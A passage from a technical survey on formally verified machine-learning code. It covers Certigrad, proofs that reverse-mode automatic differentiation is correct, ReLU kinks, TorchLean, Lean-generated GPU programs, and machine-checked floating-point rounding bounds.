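The imagined programmer makes an algebra mistake and writes −μ² instead of +μ². With μ = 1 and σ = 1, the program returns about −0.92 instead of the correct value, about −1.92.

Sampling can reveal the error, but how easily depends on which value of μ the programmer tests, because the two formulas differ by μ². At μ = 1, a hundred draws give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.12, so a gap of 1 is obvious. At μ = 0.1 the gap is only 0.01, and the programmer would need about 46,000 draws for it to reach three standard errors. At μ = 0 the formulas agree, so sampling can't reveal the error. A programmer trying to prove the formulas equal for all μ would get stuck having to show that μ² = −μ².

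In an autoencoder, this sign error would make training push the codes away from zero instead of pulling them towards it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence term should have slope μ, but the error makes it −μ, so the reported value of the term falls without limit as the codes move away. For μ = 1 and σ = 1 the divergence is 0.5, but the wrong formula gives −0.5, although a divergence can never be negative.

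Applied in sequence to a naive variational autoencoder, the two rewrites yield the estimator that practitioners already used, known as Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes.

### Training on handwritten digits

To see whether the system was practical, Selsam and colleagues trained this autoencoder on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The encoder and decoder had two layers each, and the optimizer was Adam. They also trained the same model in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, running both systems on two CPU cores. The expected loss fell at the same rate in both, but Certigrad took 7% longer for each pass through the training data.

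The difference in speed is small partly because Lean checks the proofs once, during development, so they add nothing to the running time. Most of that time goes into multiplying matrices, which Certigrad does with Eigen, an optimized C++ library. The experiment shows that a verified gradient program need not be slow on a small model. It does not show how fast the method would be on graphics chips, where speed depends on many optimizations that Certigrad lacks.

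The proof leaves out parts of the system such as Eigen and the floating-point arithmetic. The paper's only evidence about those parts is the matching loss curves, which are the kind of empirical comparison that Selsam and colleagues meant their method to replace.

### How far "bug-free" reaches

The paper claims that its implementation has no errors with respect to its specification, which is a narrower claim than its title's "bug-free" suggests. The proof justifies this claim for the backpropagation program over exact real numbers, provided the axioms are true. The proof does not cover several things that could spoil a real training run.

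Certigrad's theorem is about real numbers and ignores rounding. Rounding errors need not average to zero, so the gradients Certigrad actually computes need not be exactly unbiased. Selsam and colleagues regard rounding as a separate, well-understood class of error that further proofs could rule out.

Certigrad runs Eigen's tensor operations through a small amount of unverified C++ code, and its proof applies to a run only if those operations compute the same functions as their counterparts in Lean. Faults in such libraries are rare, but they do occur. One appeared during the pre-training of OpenAI's large language model GPT-4.5, in which Selsam had a part. *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025) lists him among the OpenAI staff who discussed the training in a video. According to quotations collected in *GPT 4.5*, the fault caused a crash only once in every hundred or thousand steps.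 Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the video, traces it to a simple summation in PyTorch, on a code path that few users reach. When the team voted on the likely cause, this explanation received the fewest votes. Fixing the fault cleared up several symptoms that had looked unrelated. A theorem like Certigrad's would not have caught it, because the theorem assumes that the library's summation is correct.

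Certigrad's specification also doesn't cover the optimizer. It consists of the main theorem about gradients and further theorems about rewrites such as reparameterization, with no theorem that Adam uses the gradients correctly or that training converges. Many convergence arguments use unbiased gradients, but an unbiased gradient doesn't guarantee that the loss will fall.

### After 2017

Selsam and colleagues published Certigrad's complete code on GitHub, but anyone who wanted to check its proof with today's Lean would first have to translate it. According to the slides *Porting Mathlib*, Lean 3 dates from 2017 and Lean 4 is not backwards compatible with it. The notice reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Lean 3's mathlib* states that Lean 3 and its mathematical library are no longer actively maintained.

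None of Certigrad's three authors appears to have published a later assessment of it. Newcomers to Lean may also not hear of it. When Johnson (2025), in *Backpropagation formalized in Lean*, asked on a Lean forum how to formalize backpropagation, the only person who replied had seen nothing there about automatic differentiation and did not mention Certigrad. That person was fairly new to Lean too, so the exchange is weak evidence.

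A new version of Certigrad could assume less mathematics. Mathlib now contains proofs of when the derivative of an integral equals the integral of the derivative, a kind of fact that the original had to assume. Recent work on gradients, including the framework by George and colleagues, uses Lean 4. The online book *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* proves the derivatives of common network layers, from convolution to self-attention, using three axioms, and an independent checker confirms that the proofs use no axioms added by the project.

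## When does automatic differentiation return the true gradient?

Automatic differentiation computes the derivatives of a program by applying the chain rule to each elementary operation that the program carries out. Training code uses the reverse-mode version because a single backward pass gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter. Certigrad's theorem concerned the average of such gradients over random draws. For a graph without randomness, the corresponding theorem is the equation that George and colleagues proved:

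backprop(G, x, ȳ) = (D⟦G⟧(x))ᵀ ȳ

The right-hand side applies the transposed derivative to the output weights ȳ. If every operation in the graph is smooth and has a correct derivative rule, the equation holds at every input. It can fail at some inputs if the graph includes functions with kinks, such as ReLU, and with rounding it holds only approximately.

### Why the backward pass works

Take two parameters, x = 2 and w = 3, and compute

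u = xw = 6, p = u² = 36, q = 5u = 30, L = p + q = 66

The value u feeds both p and q. The backward pass keeps a running total for each value, starting at 1 for L and 0 for everything else. It visits the nodes from last to first. At each node, it multiplies the node's total by the node's slope with respect to each input and adds the product to that input's total. L adds 1 to the totals of both p and q. Then q adds 5 to u's total and p adds 2u = 12, bringing it to 17. From there, u adds 17 · 2 = 34 to w's total and 17 · 3 = 51 to x's. These are the true derivatives of (xw)² + 5xw.

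A program that overwrote totals instead of adding to them would leave u's total at 12 and return 24 and 36. Both numbers have the right sign, so the loss would still fall.

To see why adding is correct in general, we can follow a small change in w forward through the graph. For each unit of change in w, u changes by 2, p by 24, q by 10 and L by 34. We then multiply each of these rates by the value's current total in the backward pass, leaving out nodes already visited.

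| Nodes visited | Totals | Sum of rate × total |
|---|---|---|
| None | L: 1 | 34 · 1 = 34 |
| L | p: 1, q: 1 | 24 · 1 + 10 · 1 = 34 |
| L, q | p: 1, u: 5 | 24 · 1 + 2 · 5 = 34 |
| L, q, p | u: 17 | 2 · 17 = 34 |
| L, q, p, u | w: 34, x: 51 | 1 · 34 + 0 · 51 = 34 |

The sum never changes. When the pass visits a node v with total v̄, the sum loses the term δv · v̄, where δv is the node's rate of change. But δv is itself the sum, over the node's inputs, of slope times rate. The lost term therefore equals exactly what the node's inputs gain. By induction over the nodes, for every change δx in the inputs,

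⟨D⟦G⟧(x) δx, ȳ⟩ = ⟨δx, backprop(G, x, ȳ)⟩

where ⟨a, b⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds the products. Only the transposed derivative applied to ȳ satisfies this for every δx, so backprop must return it.

George and colleagues split their Lean proof into two stages. The first uses only algebra to show that if each node's forward and backward rules match, then the whole graph's forward and backward passes match too. The second uses calculus to show that each forward rule is the true derivative over the real numbers. The two stages catch different mistakes. For example, if a programmer gave the sine function the derivative −cos x in both its forward and backward rules, the first stage would succeed but the second would fail.

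George and colleagues list floating-point numbers among the number systems the first stage can apply to, but the identity does not hold exactly under rounding. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits, and let f(x) = x + 0.04x, δx = 3 and ȳ = 1. The forward pass computes 3 + 0.12 and rounds it to 3.1. The backward pass computes 1 + 0.04 and rounds it to 1.0, which multiplied by δx gives 3.0 instead of 3.1.

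### One lemma for each operation

The general theorem assumes that every node in the graph has correct derivative rules, so each kind of operation needs its own lemma. The lemma is simple for matrix multiplication, because the derivative of Wx + b with respect to x is W everywhere, but other operations leave more room for mistakes.

Softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities s₁, s₂, …, has a symmetric matrix of derivatives, so one formula serves for both the forward and the backward pass. Language models usually train on the logarithm of these probabilities, and for log-softmax the two formulas differ:

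forward: δyᵢ = δxᵢ − Σⱼ sⱼ δxⱼ

backward: x̄ᵢ = ȳᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ ȳⱼ

For log-softmax with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and output weights 1 and 0, the backward formula gives the gradient (0.1, −0.1). Reusing the forward formula, which works for softmax, would incorrectly give (0.1, −0.9). TorchLean's *Autograd Proofs*, the project's guide to this part of the code, lists separate theorems for softmax and log-softmax, and the log-softmax theorem rules out this mistake.

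The lemmas that George and colleagues have proved cover much of a modern network, with some important gaps.

| Status | Operations |
|---|---|
| Proved at every input | Matrix multiplication, convolution, sums, means, tanh, sigmoid, softplus, softmax, layer normalization, cross-entropy, attention without a mask |
| Proved away from special inputs | ReLU and absolute value (no input exactly 0), logarithm (positive inputs), reciprocal (no input 0), maximum (no ties) |
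| Not covered | Max pooling, average pooling, dropout with fresh random masks, masked decoder blocks, complete GPT-style models |

Average pooling is missing because the work is unfinished. The mathematics isn't difficult, since the operation only takes means. The gap for masked decoder blocks matters more because GPT-style language models consist of them. The mask stops each position in a text from using later positions.

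### What happens at a kink

ReLU has slope 0 on the left of 0 and slope 1 on the right. A program must still return something at 0 itself, and PyTorch and TensorFlow return 0. Now consider

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

This function equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But at x = 0, the chain rule combines the conventional slopes into 0 · 1 − 0 · (−1), so the program returns 0.

No choice of slope for ReLU at 0 fixes this problem. If the slope is set to c, automatic differentiation of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at 0 returns 2c, which equals the true derivative, 1, only if c = 1/2. But ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x) also equals x, and for this expression automatic differentiation returns c² + c, which is 3/4 when c = 1/2.

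Mathematicians had already proved that for a large class of programs such inputs have measure zero, so a real number drawn at random from an interval has probability 0 of being one. This is little help with a computer, because the numbers it can represent form a finite set, which also has measure zero. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, point out that differentiation could therefore fail at every one of them, and they construct a program for which it does. A similar but simpler one is

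g(x) = x + 9 Σ꜀ [(x − c) − ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(c − x)]

where c runs over all finite 32-bit numbers. Each bracket is 0 for every x, so g(x) = x. But at x = c, the program computes a slope of 1 for the bracket belonging to c, and so it returns 10 instead of 1 at every number it can represent.

Because nobody would train such a function, Lee and colleagues studied more realistic networks, in which smooth layers alternate with activation functions that act on each entry separately. They distinguish the incorrect set of parameter settings, where the network has a derivative but automatic differentiation returns something else, from the non-differentiable set, where the network has no derivative.

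Their main theorem is that the incorrect set is empty, even over the real numbers, if every neuron has its own bias, a parameter that the network adds to the neuron's input before applying the activation function. Suppose a neuron's input is exactly at a kink in its activation function. Changing the bias alone moves the input off the kink in either direction, and the neuron's output changes at a different slope on each side. If the whole network still has a derivative at this point, the derivative of the network's output with respect to the neuron's output must be 0. The backward pass multiplies the slope chosen by convention for the kink by this 0, so the choice doesn't affect the gradient.

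Adding biases to the earlier example gives ReLU(w + b₁) − ReLU(−w + b₂). When all three parameters are 0, the program still returns a slope of 0 for w. But the function now has a kink in the direction of b₁, so this point belongs to the non-differentiable set. The theorem excludes the original error partly because it concerns the derivative with respect to all the parameters together.

Where a network with biases is not differentiable, the program still returns a Clarke subderivative, provided the slope it uses at each kink is a limit of nearby slopes, as both 0 and 1 are for ReLU. A Clarke subderivative is a limit of true gradients at neighbouring points, or a weighted average of such limits. In the example with biases, the true gradient is 0 wherever both ReLUs are inactive, and such points lie arbitrarily close to the origin, so 0 is a Clarke subderivative there. Without biases, the result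 may not be a Clarke subderivative. For example, ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(−x) has slope 1/2 to the left of 0 and slope 1 to the right, but the program returns 0 at the kink.

Lee and colleagues also bound how many parameter settings are non-differentiable. Fix every parameter except one neuron's bias. At most one value of that bias can put the neuron on a given kink, so each kink accounts for at most one setting in |M|, where |M| is the number of values a parameter can take. If the activation functions have K kinks in total, then

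non-differentiable share of settings ≤ K / |M|

For a million ReLUs and 32-bit parameters, the bound is about 0.02%. For 16-bit parameters, it exceeds 100%, so it gives no information. The bound is nearly the best possible, since Lee and colleagues construct networks whose share is at least half of it.

Training may still meet kinks often even if they occur at only a small share of settings, because it does not choose settings at random. For example, if a neuron's bias starts at 0 and all its inputs are 0, the neuron sits exactly on the kink. A program can easily check whether the network has a derivative at a particular setting. The network lacks one exactly when some neuron sits on a kink and the backward pass has computed a nonzero derivative for that neuron's output. For general programs, deciding whether a derivative exists at a given setting is NP-hard, which means that no known fast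 method always gives the answer.

These theorems do not cover some common designs. A convolution usually shares one bias among many outputs, which violates the condition that each neuron have its own. For convolutions with no trainable bias, Lee and colleagues prove only that the incorrect set is small, with a bound of the same kind. The theorems also exclude max pooling and residual connections that bypass a ReLU. A training step normally averages over a batch, but the proof that the incorrect set is empty covers only the loss on a single training example, and Lee and colleagues could not easily extend it to several.

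The theorems also assume that differentiation involves no rounding. A 2021 experiment by Bertoin and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, suggests how much this assumption matters. Bertoin's team computed gradients with ReLU's slope at 0 set to 0 and again with it set to 1, and estimated the share of 32-bit parameter settings for which the choice changed the gradient on some training example. The estimate was 0 in every case when they computed in 64 bits, but in 32 or 16 bits it was often large and sometimes reached 100%, probably because rounding can turn a tiny input to a ReLU into exactly 0.

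### Libraries that record operations as they run

The induction above starts from a finished graph. PyTorch normally records each operation as the program runs and then works backward through the record, so a proof about it must account for changing memory. *Verifying an Effect-Handler-Based Define-by-Run Reverse-Mode AD Library* (de Vilhena and Pottier, 2021) gives such a proof for a very small library, checked in Rocq. The proof uses separation logic, a logic for programs that modify memory, in which each statement describes only the memory that a piece of code uses.

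The library consists of one function, diff. Its specification is that if a value e represents the expression E, then diff e either runs forever or returns a value that represents the derivative E′. "e represents E" means that e can evaluate E with any kind of number, provided the caller supplies addition and multiplication. The library calls e with its own versions of these two operations.

Each addition or multiplication suspends the user's program and hands control to the library. The library computes the result, sets the result's derivative to 0, and resumes the program. When the rest of the program finishes, control returns to the point where the library resumed it, and the library adds the appropriate amounts to the derivatives of the operation's inputs. Control returns to the most recent operation first, so these updates happen in reverse order without an explicit list of operations.

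This approach can differentiate programs with features that diff itself does not handle. De Vilhena and Pottier give the example of a routine that computes xᵏ with a loop, a conditional and mutable variables. The library only has to process the multiplications. If a proof shows that the routine represents xᵏ, the specification of diff guarantees that its output represents kxᵏ⁻¹.

The proof relies on an invariant, a statement that remains true after every update. At each point in the backward pass, the total stored for each value not yet visited equals the derivative of the final result with respect to that value, when the operations already visited are written out as formulas. In the earlier numerical example, once the pass has visited L and q, the result is p + 5u, and the totals for p and u are 1 and 5, which match its derivatives.

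One case in the proof concerns an operation u = a + b in which a and b are the same location in memory. The derivative stored there must grow by 2ū. The library updates the derivative of a and then that of b, so it correctly adds ū twice. A program that read both old derivatives before writing either would add ū only once, but it would still pass any test in which a and b were different locations.

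Because diff returns the same kind of value it accepts, applying it twice gives a correct second derivative. George and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, covers only first derivatives, partly because the backward pass of a ReLU contains a jump, where it has no derivative.

De Vilhena and Pottier prove this strong result only for a tiny language of expressions in one variable, built from 0, 1, addition and multiplication. They also had to translate their program by hand from OCaml into a smaller language with an exact definition, and they did not prove the translation correct. Their work shows that separation logic can handle the way such libraries use memory, but it is still far from verifying a library like PyTorch.

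Other researchers have proved differentiation correct for whole programming languages, treating it as a translation from one program to another. Functions that take other functions as arguments make this difficult, because elementary calculus does not define their derivatives. De Vilhena and Pottier report that Huot, Staton and Vákár (2020) proved a forward-mode translation correct for a language with such functions. The proof uses diffeological spaces, which extend the idea of smoothness from sets of numbers to sets of functions. Mazza and Pagani (2021) treated a language with recursion and conditionals and proved that differentiation is correct almost everywhere. It can still be wrong at some inputs. For example, the program "if x = 0 then 0 else x" always returns x, so its true derivative is 1, but at x = 0 automatic differentiation returns 0 because the program takes the first branch,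 which is constant.

### TorchLean: one graph for running and proving

TorchLean, a framework by George and colleagues, includes the reverse-mode theorem in a PyTorch-like system with layers, optimizers and data loaders. It represents a model as a computation graph and uses the same graph to run the model, differentiate it and prove theorems about it. Users can evaluate the graph with real numbers, intervals or 32-bit floats. The gradient theorem applies to evaluation with real numbers.

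George and colleagues prove separate theorems linking the user's program to the graph. For a restricted class of programs, which covers only the forward computation, translation into a graph preserves the result. For programs that run one operation at a time, every completed run corresponds to a graph with the same values and gradients. They leave a proof for arbitrary TorchLean programs to future work.

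TorchLean makes a tensor's shape part of its type. If a programmer multiplies a 3 × 4 matrix by a vector of length 5, Lean rejects the program before it runs. This prevents many crashes and means that theorems need no separate conditions about matching shapes. But types cannot catch errors like the transposed square matrices in gpt-oss-20b.

The proofs also extend a little beyond the gradient. The guide lists a theorem that the backward pass for a loss starts from the weight 1, and another that plain gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L. TorchLean can also run Adam and several other optimizers, but the second theorem doesn't cover them.

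TorchLean can call GPU kernels for speed. Lean treats each kernel as an external function whose code it cannot inspect. The user assumes that the kernel agrees with the operation's definition in Lean, either exactly or within a stated tolerance, under conditions on, for example, memory layout and summation order. Tests can support this assumption, but nobody has proved it. Lean has therefore checked the derivative rules used in a GPU run, but not the kernels' arithmetic.

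The alternative is to do the arithmetic in Lean, using TorchLean's bit-by-bit definition of 32-bit numbers. George and colleagues tried this on a neural controller, a network that steers a physical system. The training also produces a Lyapunov function, whose value should fall along every path of the system, proving the system stable. One stage of training searches for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions and adjusts the networks to remove them. This stage took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, roughly 80,000 times as long. The ratio is only a rough measure of the slowdown because the two runs did not do identical work: 9 of 10 candidates had positive loss in PyTorch, compared with 7 of 10 in TorchLean.

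The delay comes from emulating in software the arithmetic that a chip does in hardware. Certigrad avoided this by leaving its arithmetic to an unverified library. Exact 32-bit semantics are fast enough for examining a small computation but too slow for training a large model.

### Generating the GPU program from the proof

In Koonce's project, the source of the online book *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, Lean generates the entire training step as one program in StableHLO, a text format for tensor operations. A compiler that the project trusts without proof then turns this program into GPU code. *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU* (Koonce, 2026) lists proofs, all over the real numbers, of the complete backward pass for five image classifiers, including ResNet-34 and a small vision transformer. The project can also train a small GPT as a demonstration, but that model is not on the list of whole-network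 proofs.

Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4's *On Verification* describes how Lean represents the backward pass as a tree whose nodes are operations such as "multiply by this matrix". One function turns the tree into the generated program's StableHLO text, and another gives the tree its mathematical meaning. A "bridge theorem" proves that this meaning equals the derivative. For a layer that only multiplies by a matrix, the theorem is immediate because both sides are the same expression. The chain rule extends the result to larger networks.

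The text comes from the same tree that the theorem describes, so a programmer cannot change the formula in one and forget to change it in the other. The function that prints the text could still contain a mistake, such as writing the wrong axis for a multiplication. Proving that function correct would require a formal definition of what StableHLO text means, and according to the appendix, none exists yet.

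Mathlib defines the derivative of a function to be 0 wherever the function is not differentiable. A ReLU layer is not differentiable when any of its inputs is exactly 0, so Mathlib sets the whole layer's derivative to 0 there, including the entries for the other inputs. For example, suppose a layer receives the inputs 0 and 2, and both outputs have weight 1. Mathlib's convention gives the gradient (0, 0), while the generated program gives (0, 1). The bridge theorem for ReLU therefore assumes that no input is exactly 0.

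Some of the project's theorems about ReLU and max pooling also prove less than their names suggest. They define the backward pass as Mathlib's derivative and then state that the two are equal. This is true by definition, so it provides no evidence about the formula the program uses. Separate theorems do prove the formula at points away from kinks.

Everything after the printed text is checked only by tests. In one set, the project trains nine small networks, with layers ranging from matrix multiplication to attention, for a single step. It then repeats the step in JAX, Google's framework, which has its own automatic differentiation. The losses at the second step agree to within 1 or 2 units in the last place, where one unit is the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers, about 0.0000001 for a loss just above 1.

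This is close agreement, but the loss is only one number. If the gradient contains an error e, the second loss changes by about η ∇L · e, so an error at right angles to the gradient could barely change it. Another 25 tests help catch such errors by comparing the derivative formulas with finite differences, but they run in 64-bit Python, so they don't test the code on the chip.

The comparison with JAX is also stronger because the two sides use different compilers: JAX uses XLA, and the project compiles its side of the test with IREE. A fault in either compiler would probably show up as a disagreement. The project's main training runs, however, use XLA. The verified version of ResNet-34 reached 74.14% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and all seven main comparisons were within 0.2 points of their JAX counterparts. These results show that generated code can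 train networks of practical size. They are weaker evidence that the code is correct, since both versions share a compiler and small errors in the gradient may not reduce accuracy.

The project has also begun to connect its proofs to 32-bit arithmetic. Without rounding, a ReLU's input only has to differ from 0, but with rounding it must be further from 0 than the accumulated rounding error, or the program may choose the wrong side of 0. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the project compared the 32-bit and 64-bit values of 29.5 million ReLU inputs and found none that fell on different sides of 0.

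This is consistent with the large effects Bertoin's team found, because they counted a parameter setting as affected if the kink mattered for even one training example. A one-in-a-hundred-million event would probably not appear among 29.5 million inputs. But in a network with 10,000 neurons, it would occur about six times in one pass through 60,000 training images.

For the same digit network, the project proves that rounding changes the outputs by at most 5,100. The largest change it measured was 0.000016.

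## What can be proved about rounding error?

A floating-point number is a whole number, the significand, multiplied by a power of two, with a sign in front. The precision P of a format is the number of binary digits in its significand. Ordinary 32-bit numbers have P = 24, or about seven decimal digits, and bfloat16 has P = 8, or between two and three decimal digits. The largest value in both formats is about 3.4 × 10³⁸ because they use the same number of bits for the exponent.

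Floating-point numbers lie further apart as they get larger. In bfloat16 the gap is 1/256 just below 1, 1/128 between 1 and 2, and 1/64 between 2 and 4. IEEE 754, the floating-point standard, requires each basic operation to return the exact result rounded once, by default to the nearest number in the format. If two numbers are equally near, the default result is the one with the even significand.

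The standard model turns this rule into an equation. If ∘ is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, then

computed(a ∘ b) = (a ∘ b)(1 + δ) + ε, with |δ| ≤ u and |ε| ≤ ω

The unit roundoff u is 2⁻ᴾ, and ω is half the smallest positive number in the format. The term δ describes ordinary rounding, and ε replaces it when a result is so close to zero that fewer than P digits are available. *LAProof*, by Kellison, Appel and colleagues, presents a library of proofs about linear algebra programs and relies on machine-checked proofs that IEEE arithmetic satisfies this model as long as no result is too large.

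Results close to zero can round to 0, which is called underflow. In float16, another 16-bit format, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a gradient of 2 × 10⁻⁸ becomes 0. Programmers often avoid this by multiplying the loss by a constant such as 1,024 before the backward pass. The gradient is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which float16 stores to within 0.2%, and the program later divides it by 1,024 in 32-bit arithmetic.

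Results that are too large overflow to infinity, and later operations can turn infinity into "not a number", as in the softplus example. The standard model does not apply to either value, so a theorem has to assume or prove that results are finite. *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) presents a Lean library of the same name, in which the function that translates floating-point numbers into real numbers sends infinity and "not a number" to 0. Without a condition that results are finite, a theorem that uses this function would treat an overflow as a zero.

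### Lost updates and the order of summation

Suppose a program adds 0.003 to a bfloat16 weight of 1. The bfloat16 values nearest the exact result, 1.003, are 1 and 1.0078. Since 1 is closer, the weight doesn't change. After a thousand such additions it is still 1, when it should be 4. Subtracting 0.003 from 1 does change the weight, because bfloat16 values are closer together just below 1. The exact result, 0.997, rounds to 0.9961, so the weight moves 30% too far.

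In general, rounding erases an update that is smaller than half the gap between the weight and the next representable number. In bfloat16, this threshold is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight. The updates AdamW lost in the Amazon tests were far below it. Training programs therefore often keep the weights in 32 bits and convert a copy to bfloat16 for the multiplications.

Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In bfloat16, (1 + 0.003) + 0.003 gives 1, but 1 + (0.003 + 0.003) gives 1.0078. The exact sum is 1.006. A chip that adds many numbers in parallel can therefore return different results for the same inputs if that order changes.

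The number of roundings matters too. A fused multiply-add computes ax + b and rounds once, while separate operations round after the multiplication and again after the addition. George and colleagues give an example in a format with P = 16, where

a = 1 + 2⁻⁹, x = 1 − 2⁻⁹, b = −1

The exact product is 1 − 2⁻¹⁸, so the fused operation returns −2⁻¹⁸. Separate operations round the product first. The gap between representable numbers just below 1 is 2⁻¹⁶, so the product rounds to 1, and adding −1 gives 0. The addition is exact, so all the error comes from rounding the product. That error is tiny compared with 1, but after the cancellation it is as large as the correct answer.

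Both programs correctly implement ax + b over the real numbers, and compilers sometimes replace one with the other. *Towards Verified Compilation of Floating-point Optimization in Scientific Computing Programs* (Tekriwal and Sarracino, 2025) proves an error bound for this replacement in one simple case.

### What the verified libraries prove

Flocq, a Rocq library by Boldo and Melquiond, provides the general theory behind much of this work. It describes a format by its base and by a function that gives the gap between neighbouring numbers at each order of magnitude. It defines rounding as dividing a number by the gap, rounding the result to a whole number, and multiplying by the gap. Near 0.003, for example, the gap in bfloat16 is 2⁻¹⁶. Dividing 0.003 by the gap gives about 196.6, which rounds to 197, and 197 × 2⁻¹⁶ is about 0.003006. Because the proofs work for any suitable gap function,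 one theorem covers many formats. Rocq Prover's *package coq-flocq* lists 17 packages that use the library, including CompCert, the verified C compiler.

Gappa and VCFloat2 automate rounding-error bounds for single expressions. Suppose x lies between 1 and 2 and a program computes x² + x in 32-bit floating point. The square is at most 4, so rounding it adds an error of at most 2⁻²³. The sum is at most 6, where the gaps between floating-point numbers are wider, so rounding it adds at most 2⁻²². The total error is therefore at most 2⁻²³ + 2⁻²², or about 0.00000036. For bounds like this, Gappa produces a proof that Rocq can check. VCFloat2 works inside Rocq, and Appel and Kellison (2024) report that its bounds are competitive with those of other tools and that its proofs take less time to check. These tools mainly handle expressions of fixed length, so a loop over an array of arbitrary length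 needs a different kind of proof.

The shortest formats need their own theory. IEEE is drafting a standard, P3109, for machine learning formats, some with as few as 3 bits. *FLoPS* (Chang, Park and Lim, 2026) presents a formal model of P3109 in Lean. An 8-bit format has only 256 codes, so P3109 saves some by having one zero and one "not a number", where IEEE 754 has two zeros and many codes for "not a number". Chang and colleagues prove that each code stands for exactly one value. While building the model, they found several errors in the draft standard, which the working group then corrected.

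Familiar theorems can fail in these formats. When P = 1, every number other than zero is a power of two up to sign, so the rule about even significands can't break a tie, and the standard uses the exponent instead. One established bound for a method of splitting numbers into two parts also fails at P = 1. But FastTwoSum, a short program that recovers rounding errors, still works. It computes

s = a + b, z = s − a, t = b − z

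with a rounding after each operation. If a's exponent is at least as large as b's, each operation rounds to nearest and nothing overflows, then s + t equals a + b exactly. With a = 1 and b = 0.003 in bfloat16, s is 1, z is 0 and t is the lost 0.003, which the program could save for the next update.

P3109 lets an operation saturate, which means returning the largest finite number instead of infinity. Chang and colleagues also found that when the addition in FastTwoSum saturates, t is exactly the amount cut off, in any rounding mode. For example, in an 8-bit format whose largest number is 224, adding 32 to 224 gives 224, and FastTwoSum returns t = 32.

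FloatLib covers a wider range of formats. Three of TorchLean's developers built it, and it handles binary and decimal numbers of any precision, P3109, and posits, an alternative format that keeps more digits for numbers near 1. For each operation it has a simple definition, which computes the exact result and rounds it, and several faster programs. The refinement theorem for each fast program states that

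fast(x, y) = definition(x, y)

for all inputs, including infinities and "not a number". A user can therefore prove an error bound once, from the definition, and then run whichever program is fastest. For 8-bit formats the fast program is a table with 65,536 entries, one for each pair of inputs.

For longer formats, the fast programs save time by dropping digits whose exact values cannot affect the result. They must still track whether any dropped digit was nonzero, because that determines whether a number lies exactly halfway between its neighbours. SoftPosit, an existing library for posits, loses this information in one routine. In one test the exact result was 64,768 + 2⁻⁴⁸, just above the midpoint between 64,512 and 65,024. SoftPosit treated it as a tie and returned the lower number. George and colleagues found this bug by comparing the two libraries' results.

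They also compared their binary definitions with TestFloat, an independent test suite, in 102,454,320 evaluations and found no differences. These tests complement the proofs because no proof in Lean can show that a definition matches the IEEE standard, which is written in English. However, about 96% of the evaluations tested fused multiply-add, and only about 4% covered all the other operations.

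Verified arithmetic in software is still slow. A 32-bit addition took 138.6 nanoseconds in FloatLib and 34.1 in MPFR, a widely used C library, and FloatLib was slower than MPFR in all 84 binary comparisons. It was faster than Universal, a C++ library for posits, in 34 of 65 comparisons, and multiplied 4,096-bit posits about 116 times as fast. At FloatLib's speed, one processor core performs about 7 million 32-bit additions a second, while a modern training chip performs hundreds of trillions of operations a second.

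### The error of a dot product

Most of the arithmetic in a training step consists of matrix multiplications, and every entry of a matrix product is a dot product, x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ. Suppose a program multiplies each pair and adds the products one at a time. The first product passes through one rounding when the program computes it and then one for each of the n − 1 additions. The later products pass through fewer. By the standard model, and leaving out underflow, each rounding multiplies a term by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u. The computed result is therefore

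x₁y₁(1 + θ₁) + … + xₙyₙ(1 + θₙ), with |θᵢ| ≤ (1 + u)ⁿ − 1

To simplify the bound, note that 1 + u ≤ eᵘ, so (1 + u)ⁿ ≤ eⁿᵘ. If nu is below 1, then eⁿᵘ ≤ 1/(1 − nu), and subtracting 1 gives

|computed − exact| ≤ nu/(1 − nu) · (|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|)

Kellison and colleagues prove the sharper version with (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 in Rocq and add a small term for underflow. Their proof also means that, apart from underflow, the computed result is the exact dot product of slightly different inputs. A later proof can then deal separately with how sensitive the problem is to its inputs.

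For n = 4,096, a typical layer width in a language model, the bound depends strongly on the format the program uses for the running total.

| Running total | Roundings per term, at most | nu | Bound, relative to the sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, one term at a time | 4,096 | 0.00024 | 0.00024 |
| bfloat16, one term at a time | 4,096 | 16 | None |
| bfloat16, adding in pairs, then pairs of pairs | 13 | 0.051 | 0.053 |

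In the second row, nu is greater than 1, so the simplified bound does not apply. The sharper version still gives a bound, but at about 8.6 million it is useless. The computation itself can also fail badly. If all 4,096 products are 1, the bfloat16 total stops at 256 instead of reaching 4,096, because 257 lies halfway between 256 and 258 and rounds back to 256, which has the even significand.

Adding in pairs avoids this because each term passes through only 12 additions. Kellison and colleagues prove that their error bound for sums holds for any order of the terms, as long as the program adds them one at a time. Parallel programs usually combine partial sums, so they need a separate theorem, which can also be proved by counting roundings.

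Many programs multiply bfloat16 numbers but keep the total in 32 bits. The product of two 8-bit significands has at most 16 bits, so in the normal range the multiplications are exact and only the additions round. If the program then converts the total back to bfloat16, that rounding can add an error of 0.4%, about 16 times the bound for the whole sum.

The posit standard defines an accumulator 16 times as wide as the posits themselves. In FloatLib, George and colleagues prove that it can add more than two billion products of ordinary posits without rounding until the program converts the total back to a posit, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result.

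Even the 32-bit bound allows a larger relative error when terms cancel. If 4,096 terms of size 1 have random signs, their total is typically around 64, but their absolute values add up to 4,096. An error of 0.00024 times the sum of absolute values is about 1, or 1.6% of the total. Gradients are sums of contributions with different signs, so some entries can have much larger relative errors than the bounds in the table.

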